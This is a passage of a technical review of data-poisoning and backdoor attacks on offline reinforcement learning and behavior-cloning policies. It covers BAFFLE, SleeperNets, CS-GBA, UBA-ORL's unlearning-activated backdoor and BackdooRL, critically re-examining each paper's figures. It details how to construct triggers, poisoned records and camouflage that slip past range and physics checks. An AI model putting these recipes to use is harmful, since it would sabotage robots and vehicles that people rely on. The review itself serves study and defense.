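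| Hopper medium-replay, CQL | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 86.1 | 19.2 |

The policy contrast attack did more damage than random negation on five of the six logs, though often not much more. The average score fell from 81 on clean data to 69 with random negation and 55 with policy contrast. On two logs, one of the adapted attacks did the most damage, by a very large margin on HalfCheetah's medium-replay log. The policy contrast method therefore doesn't find the worst possible attack for a given budget.

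The attack did much less harm when it only promoted the bad policy or only demoted the good ones. Halving the limit on each change did not weaken it. On Hopper's medium-expert log, the attack lowered the scores of all four algorithms tested, though AWAC, which trains its policy by weighted imitation as IQL does, held up much better than the rest. But weighted imitation did not protect IQL on Walker2d.

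### Removing rare sequences of actions

An attacker who can alter states and actions can also keep the policy from learning behavior it needs. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025), describes an attack on short sequences that are rare in the log. In driving data, for example, turns are much rarer than straight stretches, but the car will crash if the policy never learns to turn.

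The attack sorts all state-action pairs into a few groups of similar behavior, eight in the Walker2d test. It describes each five-step sequence by the groups it passes through, merging repeats, so that 3-3-3-7-7 becomes the pattern 3-7. For each sequence with one of the rarest patterns, it generates several slightly altered versions and keeps the one whose pattern is most common in the log. This removes the rare behavior and makes the common behavior slightly more common.

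Zhou and colleagues justify this with a bound on coverage. If the learned policy is at most C times as likely as the behavior policy to take any logged action, it is at most C^l times as likely to produce a sequence of l steps. With C = 3, a five-step sequence can be up to 243 times as likely. Their bound permits larger value errors as this factor grows, but a larger bound doesn't prove a larger error. Their definition also counts only sequences that occur in the data, so it omits any sequence that the attack removes entirely.

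In the main test, the attacker could alter 1% of the dataset, or about 10,000 of the million transitions in each walking-robot log if the rate counts transitions. The attacker could change each coordinate by up to 5% of the largest value in its state or action vector, which can be a large change for a small coordinate. For example, if the largest entry is 10 and another is 0.1, the attacker could move the smaller one by 0.5.

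Zhou and colleagues attacked CQL, BCQ, behavior cloning and BEAR, another algorithm that keeps the policy close to the logged actions. They trained the policies on three walking robots and a simulated driving task. The attack cut the policies' reward by 83% on average, and by 90% when the attacker formed the groups from the internal features of a trained agent. On Walker2d, CQL's return fell from 3,132 to 438, or to 952 when the attacker had access to only a random 1% of the log.

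Zhou and colleagues found that their choice of sequences did more harm than random selection under the same 5% limit. It also did more harm than deleting the rare sequences outright. They attribute this to their attack distorting the common patterns as well as removing the rare ones.

The size of these effects needs replication, because Zhou and colleagues list one fixed random seed per simulator and offline training varies a good deal between runs. A loss of 83% is too large to dismiss as ordinary noise, but the smaller differences between versions of the attack could be noise. The effect on behavior cloning is especially surprising, since its return on Hopper fell from 3,450 to 384 although 99% of the data was untouched. In Yang and colleagues' tests, cloning lost much less when 30% of the actions had larger errors chosen to do harm. The loss of rare recovery movements might explain the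 difference, but Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the policies had lost them.

### Spending the budget where it counts

There is firmer evidence that targeting matters in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu, Zhao and Li, 2025), where every score is an average over five training runs. The attack concentrates on records with a large *temporal-difference error* δ, the gap between the Bellman target and the current Q-value. If εᵢ is the size of the change to record i, the attacker solves:

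maximize Σ |δᵢ|εᵢ, subject to Σ εᵢ² ≤ C

The solution makes each change proportional to the record's error. For two records with errors of 1 and 7 and a budget C of 50, changing both by 5 gives a total of 5 + 35 = 40, while changing them by 1 and 7 gives 1 + 49 = 50. The total only roughly measures damage, because it leaves out how strongly each record affects the network's parameters.

Qiu and colleagues compared this attack with three simpler ones on Walker2d. The table gives raw returns at the most damaging setting. "Harmful direction" means the attacker used gradients to decide which way to change a record.

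| Victim | Clean | Random records, random noise | Random records, harmful direction | High-error records, equal changes | Changes proportional to error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 3,718 | 3,152 | 2,129 | 929 | 681 |
| BCQ | 2,984 | 2,751 | 1,653 | 652 | 522 |
| BEAR | 2,763 | 2,526 | 1,524 | 565 | 411 |
| IQL | 1,779 | 1,746 | 1,587 | 1,291 | 1,197 |

Random noise reduced CQL's return by 15%, and the full attack reduced it by 82%. Choosing the direction of the changes and choosing which records to change each accounted for a large part of the difference. Making the changes proportional to the error added less, but it worked better than making them equal in 27 of the 28 combinations of victim and setting.

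IQL lost only 33% of its return, though it started from a much lower score. At three of the seven settings, changing records with high temporal-difference error harmed IQL less than making equal changes to random records, so this error does not reliably show which records matter for every algorithm.

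## How are backdoors planted through an offline reinforcement learning dataset?

A backdoored policy must perform like a clean policy while the trigger is absent and act harmfully once it appears. Gong and colleagues explain why adding the trigger to some logged states and lowering the rewards there isn't enough to produce the harmful behavior. A low reward makes the learner less likely to repeat the logged action, but it doesn't show which action to take instead. If a normal push gets no reward when the trigger is present, Hopper may switch to a slightly gentler push and keep hopping. A policy trained by behavior cloning wouldn't change at all, because cloning ignores rewards.

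The attacker therefore has to supply harmful actions. Searching the log for low-reward actions doesn't reliably find them, because the log usually comes from a fairly competent policy.

### How BAFFLE builds a poisoned record

Gong and colleagues' attack, BAFFLE, gets its harmful actions from a deliberately bad policy, in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary offline RL algorithm on the log, but have it minimize the return instead of maximizing it.
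2. Pick 10% of the transitions at random, and replace the action in each with the one the bad policy would take.
3. Write the trigger into the state, and set the reward to the 75th percentile of all rewards in the log.

The attacker changes a transition (s, a, r, s′) to (s + δ, a_w, r₇₅, s′), where δ is the trigger, a_w is the bad action and r₇₅ is the new reward. This reward is high enough to make the bad action attractive, but not so high that it stands out.

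A fixed log suits the first step, training a policy to minimize its return, because the log already covers many postures. An online agent with the same goal would fall over at once and never learn how to fail from other postures. On Hopper, the bad policy had a return of 252, compared with 3,559 for the best clean policy.

For the walking robots, the trigger sets three velocity readings to their median values. In the fourth task, a driving simulation called Carla-Lane, the policy sees a 48 × 48 pixel camera image, and the trigger is a white 4 × 4 pixel square in the top left corner.

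### When changing the reward cannot work

BAFFLE does not change the next state, which probably explains much of its success. Two counterexamples from research on online learning show what goes wrong when an attacker relies on rewards. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) considers an attacker who wants the agent to take one target action whenever the trigger is present. The attacker gives a fixed reward of c for the target action and −c for any other.

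Suppose the target action ends the episode, while another action keeps it going and lets the agent collect c at every later step. With γ = 0.9, the two are worth:

target action: c

other action: −c + 0.9c + 0.81c + … = −c + 9c = 8c

The agent avoids the target action, and a larger c doesn't help because both totals grow with it.

The other counterexample shows how fixed rewards can harm normal behavior. An agent can take a fast or a slow path to a finish with reward c. The slow path takes one more step, which gives the agent another chance to encounter the trigger and collect the attacker's reward. If the trigger appears in 10% of states and γ is 0.99, the slow path has a value of about 1.17c, compared with 1.08c for the fast one. The agent learns to take the slow path, although the fast one is better in the real task. In a fixed log, this happens only if triggered states also appear as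 next states.

The SleeperNets attack avoids both problems by adjusting each reward to cancel the estimated value of what follows. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea prove that the best policy under these rewards always takes the target action when triggered and otherwise solves the original task. But the rewards can fall far outside the task's normal range. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) reports that SleeperNets and an older fixed-reward attack produced rewards from −5 to +6 in an Atari game whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a simple range check would detect both attacks.

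If the attacker has to keep rewards between 0 and 1, a target action that ends the episode is worth at most 1. An alternative that earns 1 at every later step is worth γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 at γ = 0.99, so no permitted change to the rewards can make the target action the better choice. Rathbun and colleagues get around this by waiting until the episode has finished, choosing steps that led to high returns, and relabeling the recorded actions as the target action. The learner then attributes the good actions' results to the target action.

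BAFFLE's records have a similar effect. Suppose a healthy posture has a value of 100, a fallen one has a value of 0, and a violent lunge makes Hopper fall. An attacker using a true record of the lunge would have to add about 99 to its reward to make it look as good as a sound push. If the attacker instead takes a record of a sound push and changes the action to the lunge, the Bellman target is still r + 0.99 × 100, so the reward needs little or no inflation. However, the recorded action no longer matches the next state, which a physics check could reveal.

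### BAFFLE's results

Gong and colleagues trained nine algorithms on poisoned logs for Hopper (medium-expert), HalfCheetah and Walker2d (both medium), and Carla-Lane. Without the trigger, the poisoned policies performed 3.4% worse on average than clean ones. The largest drop was about 35%, for BEAR on Hopper, where its results vary a lot anyway.

They then showed each policy the trigger for 20 steps in a row, starting at a random moment. The table gives the percentage drop in performance, on a scale from 0 for the deliberately bad policy to 100 for the best clean policy. Of the algorithms not yet introduced, PLAS-P uses a generative model of the logged actions to restrict its choices, and SAC-off is an offline version of soft actor-critic, an online algorithm.

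| Algorithm | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Carla-Lane | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWAC | 65.7 | 67.7 | 71.1 | 48.9 | 63.4 |
| Behavior cloning | 86.4 | 41.3 | 76.2 | 35.5 | 59.9 |
| BCQ | 57.8 | 52.1 | 61.8 | 54.4 | 56.5 |
| BEAR | 62.2 | 78.9 | 50.2 | 52.7 | 61.0 |
| CQL | 48.2 | 58.9 | 54.9 | 36.1 | 49.5 |
| IQL | 80.2 | 59.4 | 63.5 | 9.1 | 53.0 |
| PLAS-P | 82.8 | 40.0 | 74.1 | 64.2 | 65.3 |
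| SAC-off | 0.4 | 33.8 | 47.7 | 94.0 | 44.0 |
| TD3+BC | 85.5 | 53.4 | 76.5 | 32.3 | 61.9 |
| Average | 63.2 | 53.9 | 64.7 | 47.4 | |

The trigger itself does little harm to a clean policy. When Gong and colleagues showed it for one step in every 20, performance fell by 3.3% in clean policies and 27.4% in poisoned ones.

SAC-off has the smallest average drop, mostly because it performed poorly even without the trigger. Its return on Hopper was only 496 without the trigger, and on HalfCheetah it ran backward. In the driving results, poor performance makes the drop look larger instead. SAC-off's 94% drop there is a fall from −16 to −135, by a policy that couldn't drive even without the trigger. Only behavior cloning, BCQ, CQL and IQL learned to drive reasonably well from the poisoned log, and their average drop was about 34%, not 47.4%.

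Behavior cloning had the largest drop in return on Hopper, from 3,544 to 699. Gong and colleagues call it more vulnerable than other algorithms, but its average drop is the fifth largest among the nine algorithms. The false actions all come from the same bad policy and always appear with the same trigger, so they don't cancel out as scattered noise would.

Pessimism offers little protection for a related reason. Almost every record with the trigger also has a bad action, so the bad action is the one the data supports in triggered states.

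### Sustained and intermittent triggers

A trigger does more damage when it lasts. On the walking robots, one triggered step in every 50 adds up to 20 steps per 1,000-step episode, the same as the sustained trigger:

| Twenty triggered steps | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step in every 50 | 28.3% | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| All in a row | 63.2% | 53.9% | 64.7% |

A robot can probably recover from one bad torque if the next 49 are good, but 20 bad ones in a row can make it fall. Behavior cloning on Hopper was unusually fragile, and its performance fell 62.5% even with the spaced-out trigger. Gong and colleagues describe 20 steps as 5% of an episode, but 20 steps is 2% of an episode for the walking robots and about 10% for the driving task, whose episodes averaged 200 steps.

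The attacker doesn't have to reproduce the trigger exactly, since small random errors in it changed the average drop by only 0.6 percentage points. Gong and colleagues also found that further training on clean data barely weakened the backdoor.

### Fitting the poison to a pessimistic learner

BAFFLE chooses records at random, and its bad actions may be very unlike the logged ones. A pessimistic algorithm may still treat such an action as unsupported and lower its value, because neural networks generalize from untriggered states to triggered ones. *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed for this case, which alters 5% of transitions instead of 10%. The attacker first trains a Q-function on the clean log, then makes three changes to BAFFLE's method.

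As in Qiu and colleagues' attack without a trigger, the attacker concentrates on the records with the largest temporal-difference errors.

The trigger is a state feature set to a value that is within its normal range but doesn't fit the other features. The attacker finds a feature that is strongly correlated with others, sets it to its 95th percentile and leaves the rest unchanged. In a table of people's measurements, this would be like giving a small child the height of a tall adult. A check on each feature's range would miss the trigger, but the attack writes exactly the same number into 5% of the records, so a simple count of repeated values might reveal it.

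For the harmful action, the attacker starts from the logged action and takes a few small steps in the direction that lowers its estimated value:

new action = a − η × (gradient of Q with respect to a)

The small step size η and the limited number of steps keep the poisoned action close to the behavior in the log. If a good torque is 0.5, the poisoned record might contain 0.3 rather than −1. The attacker leaves the next state unchanged, as in BAFFLE.

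The paper is unclear about which reward the attacker used. Its text specifies the maximum reward, while its pseudocode specifies the 75th percentile. The maximum would give the agent a stronger incentive to learn the backdoor but would be easier to spot.

Zhao and colleagues compared the two attacks on medium-quality logs. The table shows returns without the trigger and with it at every tenth step.

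| Log | Victim | BAFFLE, 10% of transitions | CS-GBA, 5% of transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | CQL | 3,402 → 1,336 | 3,430 → 452 |
| Walker2d | IQL | 1,227 → 511 | 1,429 → 141 |
| Walker2d | BCQ | 2,052 → 1,081 | 2,035 → 372 |
| HalfCheetah | CQL | 4,695 → 2,944 | 4,726 → 2,873 |
| HalfCheetah | IQL | 4,641 → 3,367 | 4,672 → 2,395 |
| HalfCheetah | BCQ | 4,591 → 3,569 | 4,607 → 3,288 |
| Hopper | CQL | 951 → 29 | 1,941 → 33 |
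| Hopper | IQL | 1,006 → 37 | 1,057 → 35 |
| Hopper | BCQ | 2,157 → 2,043 | 2,174 → 1,139 |

With half as much poisoned data, CS-GBA did about as much damage as BAFFLE or more in every row. It also left CQL's normal performance on Hopper intact, while BAFFLE halved it. Zhao and colleagues attribute that drop to BAFFLE's trigger, which uses median velocities. Because these are common, the policy may respond to ordinary states as if they contained the trigger.

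The advantage depends heavily on how often the trigger appears. On Walker2d, CQL's return fell only from 3,430 to 3,166 when the trigger appeared every 20 steps instead of every 10. A single 20-step trigger lowered the Walker2d return to 1,791, but on HalfCheetah the same trigger only lowered CQL's return from 4,726 to 4,371.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced one component of the attack at a time, with CQL as the victim. Choosing records at random instead of by error raised the triggered return on Walker2d from 452 to 2,972. That gap also comes from tests that triggered every tenth step. With a 20-step trigger, the two selection methods gave nearly equal returns (1,803 and 1,791).

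On Hopper, CQL's normal return fell to between 937 and 997 when the attack used the median trigger, generated harmful actions by another method, or doubled the amount of poison. It is odd that such different changes had almost the same effect. CQL may simply train unstably on this log, and the results include no measure of variation between training runs.

BAFFLE's measured effect has differed widely between laboratories. Gong and colleagues reported that a 20-step trigger cut the return of CQL on HalfCheetah's medium dataset from 4,700 to 1,710. When Zhao and colleagues ran BAFFLE on the same task, the return fell only from 4,695 to 4,576. The evidence that both attacks can plant a backdoor is therefore stronger than the evidence for how they rank.

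### A backdoor that a deletion request switches on

Privacy laws can entitle people to have their data erased, and some services can also remove its influence from a trained model, a process called *machine unlearning*. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UBA-ORL*, show how an attacker could use such a service to activate a backdoor. The attacker contributes two batches of episodes:

- **Backdoor episodes** contain the trigger, harmful actions and a 75th-percentile reward, as in BAFFLE.
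- **Camouflage episodes** contain the same trigger and the same high reward, but keep the original good actions.

While the dataset contains both the backdoor and camouflage batches, the policy trains on good and bad actions paired with the trigger, and the good ones can largely suppress the backdoor. Later, the attacker asks the service to delete the camouflage batch. Deleting it leaves the backdoor episodes in the dataset, with only bad actions paired with the trigger.

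Wang and colleagues tested this on Hopper and Walker2d with a trigger that lasted up to ten steps. They altered 15% of episodes for BCQ on Hopper and 10% in the other five cases. Between 2.5% and 5% of episodes carried the backdoor, and the other altered episodes were camouflage. To simulate deletion, they removed the camouflage and retrained from scratch. Each arrow goes from a policy's return without the trigger to its return with it, and each percentage is relative to that policy's return without the trigger.

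| Task and victim | Before deletion | Drop | After deletion | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3+BC | 3,646 → 3,473 | 4.8% | 3,637 → 2,703 | 25.7% |
| Hopper, BCQ | 3,443 → 2,780 | 19.2% | 3,595 → 1,969 | 45.2% |
| Hopper, IQL | 3,600 → 2,664 | 26.0% | 2,825 → 1,715 | 39.3% |
| Walker2d, TD3+BC | 3,272 → 3,141 | 4.0% | 3,116 → 2,330 | 25.2% |
| Walker2d, BCQ | 1,716 → 1,822 | −6.2% | 2,654 → 1,777 | 33.1% |
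| Walker2d, IQL | 1,712 → 1,494 | 12.7% | 1,438 → 974 | 32.3% |

Removing the camouflage episodes increased the average drop in return from 10.1% to 33.5%. Deleting the same number of clean episodes had much less effect. For TD3+BC on Hopper, the trigger reduced return by 173 points before any deletion, 244 after clean episodes were deleted, and 934 after the camouflage was deleted. The backdoor therefore probably grew stronger because the camouflage was removed, not because the agent was retrained.

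The attack clearly hid the backdoor in only some of these cases. IQL on Hopper already lost 26.0% before deletion, which Wang and colleagues count as a failure of concealment if the reviewer tolerates only smaller losses. With a 20-step trigger, the same policy lost 44.6% before deletion and 44.3% after, so the deletion did not activate the backdoor. For BCQ on Walker2d, the drop grew because the retrained policy did much better without the trigger, while its return with the trigger hardly changed.

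A comparison with BAFFLE gives another reason to suspect noise. With the same trigger and 10% backdoor data but no camouflage, BAFFLE caused an average drop of 16.0%, and no drop for IQL on Hopper. It is hard to see why camouflage would make a backdoor more visible, or why half as much backdoor data or less would do more damage. Differences between training runs may account for part of the discrepancy.

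The attack also needs a deletion service that tracks which episodes belong to which batch, lets a contributor delete one batch while keeping another, and then updates the policy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack fails if the service can only delete everything from a contributor, though an attacker with two accounts could presumably get around that. Full retraining isn't essential. In the three cases where they tried TrajDeleter, a faster approximate method, it produced 69–91% of the increase that retraining did.

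Camouflage is useful only against someone who can find or guess the trigger, because ordinary tests without the trigger would miss an uncamouflaged backdoor too. It might deceive a tool that searches trained policies for hidden triggers, but Wang and colleagues did not test one. They also chose the mix of backdoor and camouflage episodes separately for each case and trained the bad policy with the victim's algorithm. A real attacker might not know enough to do either.

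### Decision transformers

BAFFLE's high rewards have less effect on a decision transformer, because it has no Q-function for them to distort. In *TrojanTO*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) changed the reward attached to the attacker's action and found almost no effect on the backdoor or on normal performance. The trigger and the choice of target action mattered much more.

TrojanTO changes the weights of a finished model rather than poisoning its dataset, although the paper that introduces it compares it with BAFFLE. The attacker uses ten trajectories to train the backdoor, controls the loss function at each stage, and alternately adjusts the trigger and the model to suit each other. This requires write access to the weights, which someone who republishes a pretrained model would have, but someone who contributes data would not.

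Dai and colleagues counted an attack as successful if every component of the model's action was close to the target at a single triggered step. Averaged over three model designs and six tasks, TrojanTO succeeded 71.9% of the time, while BAFFLE-style poisoning of 10% of the data succeeded 36.9% of the time. The ten trajectories TrojanTO needs equal about 0.3% of an average dataset. This figure isn't comparable with BAFFLE's 10%, because TrojanTO's attacker uses the data to retrain a model, while BAFFLE's attacker corrupts the victim's training data.

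Other tests in the same paper are more informative about attackers who can only alter the dataset. In one, poisoning 10% of trajectories gave a success rate of 62.3% on Hopper, 9.3% on HalfCheetah and zero on Walker2d. Poisoning half the trajectories raised the rate on Walker2d only to 3%.

The attack's success rate depends heavily on the target action. In a separate test with 10% of trajectories poisoned, the attacker could almost always make HalfCheetah and Walker2d apply full torque at every joint. When the target was zero torque, the success rate was 77.7% on HalfCheetah and 11% on Walker2d.

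A dataset backdoor can do harm even when it misses its exact target. Dai and colleagues found that a model with a BAFFLE-style backdoor scored 0.75 without the trigger and 0.48 when the trigger lasted 20 steps, compared with 1 for a clean decision transformer. Because the model lost a quarter of its normal performance even without the trigger, this backdoor would also be easier to notice before deployment.

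## How do poisoned demonstrations affect behavior cloning?

Behavior cloning doesn't use rewards, so an attacker has to change the recorded observations, change the recorded actions, or choose which demonstrations go into the dataset. An attack that changes only the observations is called *clean-label poisoning* because every recorded action is still right for the scene. A reviewer who checks the actions will therefore find nothing wrong with them.

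An attacker may be able to poison a dataset just by choosing which demonstrations to contribute. If they upload only drives in which a certain billboard stands beside a straight road, the billboard is correlated with accelerating in the data, even though no one edited a frame.

### Why cloning learns a rare pattern and ignores noise

Random noise in 30% of transitions barely hurt cloning in the tests described earlier, while a red patch on 2.31% of frames gave an attacker almost full control. The loss function explains both results. With discrete actions, cloning minimizes the average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs. For a group of frames that the policy can't tell apart, the minimum is where each action's probability equals its share of the records:

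π(a|s) = (records of action a in the group) / (all records in the group)

Suppose 100 similar frames all show a left turn, and someone replaces the action in 20 of them with a random choice among five actions. About 84 frames still show a left turn and about four show each of the other four actions, so a policy that picks the most likely action still turns left.

Now suppose a red patch appears only on frames where the driver accelerates. Among patched frames, the share of "gas" is 100%, whether there are ten such frames or 10,000. The poisoning rate drops out of the ratio. It still affects whether training picks up the pattern at all, and a single weight w, running from "patch present" to "gas", shows how. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is

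−Σ (1 − π(gas|s)), summed over the patched frames

Every term has the same sign, so every patched frame increases w, and no other frame decreases it. The terms are largest where the policy is unsure whether to accelerate, so the patch can help the learner even though all the actions are correct. This is only a sketch, because real networks share weights between features.

Noise doesn't always cancel out, though. Yang and colleagues added random errors that left the recorded actions centered on the correct ones. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, instead replaced the actions in up to 20% of state-action pairs, either with random values between −1 and 1 or with one of those two extremes. Plain cloning did far worse on Hopper and other simulated robots. These replacements average zero, so at 20% they would pull a correct torque of 0.9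 down to an average of 0.72. More data can't remove this bias. Consistent with this explanation, cloning with 15% of pairs corrupted did not reach expert level even when the dataset grew from 5,000 to 80,000 pairs.

### A red patch on the accelerator frames

Kalra and colleagues ran the patch experiment in a November 2025 study that they describe as the first analysis of clean-label backdoors in behavior cloning. The task is Car Racing, a simple driving game. The policy takes a 96 × 96 pixel color image as input and outputs one of five actions: gas, brake, left, right or nothing. The demonstrations come from a reinforcement learning agent trained for a million steps. The attacker puts a solid red square, 3 × 3 pixels or about 0.1% of the image, in the top left corner of some frames whose recorded action is "gas".

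Kalra and colleagues varied the share of gas frames with the patch from 0% to 100% and trained five policies at each level. Control by the trigger here means the share of patched frames on which the policy accelerates. Patching 5% of gas frames, which is 2.31% of the whole dataset, raised control to about 100%, and it stayed there at every higher level. (The 96% given earlier comes from another comparison, with ten policies.)

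The reward in normal driving stayed about level until 70–80% of gas frames had the patch. It then fell sharply, and at 100% it collapsed. Kalra and colleagues suspect unstable training, but counting the frames gives a simpler explanation. Their two percentages imply that gas frames make up about 46% of the data. If the attacker patches a fraction f of them, the share of gas among the remaining unpatched frames is

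0.46(1 − f) / (1 − 0.46f)

The share of clean-looking frames that show the car accelerating is 45% at f = 0.05, about 15% at f = 0.8 and zero at f = 1. At f = 1, the policy therefore learns not to accelerate when the patch is missing. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has no reason to set f anywhere near 1.

The type of patch made some difference. In a separate comparison, again with 5% of gas frames poisoned, the results were:

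| Patch | Control by the trigger | Average normal reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 861 |
| Solid red | 98% | 833 |
| Fixed random-looking pixels | 85% | 848 |
| Slight brightening of the existing pixels | 88% | 878 |

The two subtler patches reached nearly full control when 20–25% of gas frames contained them, or roughly 9–12% of the dataset. Kalra and colleagues tried square patches from one pixel wide to the full width of the image, and control leveled off at about 5 × 5 pixels. It leveled off at about the same size when they poisoned 20% of gas frames.

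All these numbers come from one simulated game, one small network and an artificial demonstrator whose driving is probably more consistent than a person's. The counting argument should apply to other tasks, but the 2.31% figure may not, because it depends on how easily a network can detect a bright square that is always in the same place.

### Choosing the moment

Making a car accelerate on a straight road does little harm. Kalra and colleagues therefore gave the attacker a budget of 100 triggered steps per drive and compared two ways of spending it. One chose the steps at random. The other used the entropy of the policy's output:

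H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over the five actions

Entropy is low when the policy puts nearly all its probability on one action. The attacker shows the trigger only when H is below 0.005 and the chosen action is something other than gas. With natural logarithms, that threshold means the policy is more than 99.9% sure. These are likely to be moments when only one action will do, such as the middle of a sharp bend. (The study's discussion section describes them as states of high uncertainty, which is the reverse of what the method selects.)

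| Patch | No trigger | 100 random steps | 100 low-entropy steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid red | 833 | 795 | −4,732 |
| Fixed random-looking pixels | 858 | 842 | 577 |

With random timing, the drops were small enough to be chance, given the standard errors. Well-chosen timing did severe damage with the red patch, but the average of −4,732 is a poor guide to a typical drive. Its standard error over 100 drives was 1,179, which implies a standard deviation of nearly 12,000. A minority of extremely bad drives must therefore account for most of the loss.

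The timed attack also requires more access than the poisoning does, because the attacker has to read the policy's action probabilities at every step and insert the patch into the camera feed within a single frame. Someone who sticks a red square on a road sign can't do either of these things, but could put the sign at a bend.

### What one wrong action costs

Timing matters this much because of the compounding errors described at the start. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) use u for the most that one wrong action can add to the total future cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. This quantity is small if the expert can recover quickly, but it can be as large as the number of steps left if the mistake is irreversible.

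No expert takes over when a cloned policy makes a mistake. Suppose a trigger makes a car accelerate for one step at step 200 of a 1,000-step drive. The attack spoils only five steps if the policy recovers in five, but it spoils the remaining 800 if the car leaves the road and the demonstrations contain no examples of getting back on. Most of the damage from a brief trigger can therefore come after the trigger is gone, from mistakes that the poisoned records never taught.

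Robots that choose continuous torques may be more vulnerable to poisoned demonstrations than a car that chooses among five actions. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a smooth, deterministic cloned policy can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even in systems where disturbances die out on their own. With discrete actions, the growth is at most polynomial. Their proof concerns constructed worst cases and ordinary learning errors, so it doesn't predict what a trigger would do to a given robot. They also prove that sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem.

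*Action chunking* complicates this further. A policy that uses it predicts several actions from one observation and carries them out before observing again. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, report that nearly every large robot policy now does this. If a policy uses a camera image once every ten steps, a trigger visible for a single frame has a one-in-ten chance of appearing in that image, but if it does, it can determine the next ten actions. Lazzati and colleagues also found that chunking reduces compounding error, which might help a robot recover afterward. They did not study triggers, so the net effect is unknown.

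### BackdooRL and the attacks that followed

An earlier attack used imitation itself to install the backdoor. In *BackdooRL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) considered two-player games between simulated robots, in which the trigger is something the opponent does. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Train one policy to win, and another to lose as fast as possible by reversing the reward and adding a penalty for every step.
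2. Write a program that follows the winning policy until the opponent shows the trigger, and then switches to the losing one.
3. Record many games, some with the trigger and some without.
4. Clone the recordings into a single network with a short-term memory.

The last step removes the visible switch from the program and hides it in the network's weights. The memory lets the policy keep losing after the trigger ends. In every game, the trigger was the opponent standing still for a while.

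| Game | Wins / losses without trigger | Wins / losses with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Race, four-legged robots | 49.9% / 45.0% | 23.8% / 73.8% |
| Race, humanoids | 47.1% / 52.2% | 9.9% / 20.8% |
| Blocking a runner, humanoids | 49.9% / 50.1% | 17.0% / 83.0% |
| Sumo, humanoids | 28.1% / 29.7% | 10.9% / 34.4% |

The remaining games were ties. The victim's win rate fell by 17 to 37 percentage points, but in the humanoid race the victim also lost less often, because 69% of the games ended in a tie. No experiment tests a clean policy against an opponent that stands still, so some of the effect may come from the opponent's unfamiliar behavior rather than the backdoor.

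BackdooRL needed much more poisoned data than the red patch did. In the four-legged race, the victim won 44.2% of triggered games when 10% of the data was poisoned (apparently counted in episodes) and 26.0% when 40% was. A pause in an opponent's movement is probably much harder to learn than a red square, and the network has to remember it. Longer pauses worked better. The victim won 40.9% of these races after a five-step pause and 5.0% after a 100-step one. The attacker in BackdooRL is a developer who controls the whole training process, but since the backdoor enters through the recordings, a supplier of demonstrations might be able to do something similar.

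A year later, *PolicyCleanse* (2022) called BackdooRL the only effective backdoor attack known for competitive games. Researchers have since extended the idea to cooperating teams. *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes attacks in which one backdoored member harms the whole team, including one triggered by distance. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), the attacker can't alter the victim's data or rewards and plants the backdoor only through its own legal moves while the victim trains against it. This attack works only on a learner that is still interacting, so it falls outside the offline setting. BackdooRL's method is still used as a test case. In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) model their backdoors on a network that imitates a mixture of winning and fast-failing games.

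The nearest equivalent on real machines is a small experiment by Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*. They poisoned five demonstrations, a tenth of the training set, for two industrial arms that sorted screws and packed items. In each, an ordinary workshop object lay at the edge of the camera's view, and they altered one segment of the movement so that the arm dropped what it was lifting. This isn't clean-label poisoning, because the recorded actions are wrong. Across both arms and both tasks, the policies completed the task in 37 of 40 attempts without the object in view and dropped the item in 36 of 40 with it.

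The drop is within the arm's normal limits on speed and force, so a safety system that checks only those limits would allow it. Each combination had ten attempts, so a result of nine out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to almost 100%. Still, the pattern was the same in all four combinations, and the policy used action chunking. The object stayed in view throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what effect a brief glimpse would have.

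### Diffusion policies, inferred rewards and poor demonstrators

Many recent robots use a *diffusion policy*, which starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a sequence of actions that suits the camera image. There seems to be little published work on poisoning the demonstrations for these policies. In principle, averaging protects them less. In the earlier example of nine demonstrations with a torque of 0.5 and one with −0.5, a policy trained on squared error outputs 0.4, while a diffusion policy could output 0.5 nine times in ten and the attacker's −0.5 the other time. This may be rare in practice, since Lazzati and colleagues note that trained diffusion policies seldom produce several distinct actions for the same situation.

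There is better evidence that fixed patterns can control diffusion policies. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked trained policies without poisoning any data. They searched for one faint pattern that would make a simulated robot arm fail when added to every camera image. The diffusion policy's success rate fell from 100% to 47% at lifting a cube, from 97% to zero at moving a can, and from 96% to 1% at fitting a nut onto a rod. Random noise under the same strength limit left its success rate at 96% or higher on all three tasks. A diffusion policy therefore offers no general protection against a consistent pattern, and a poisoner can also train the policy to respond to one.

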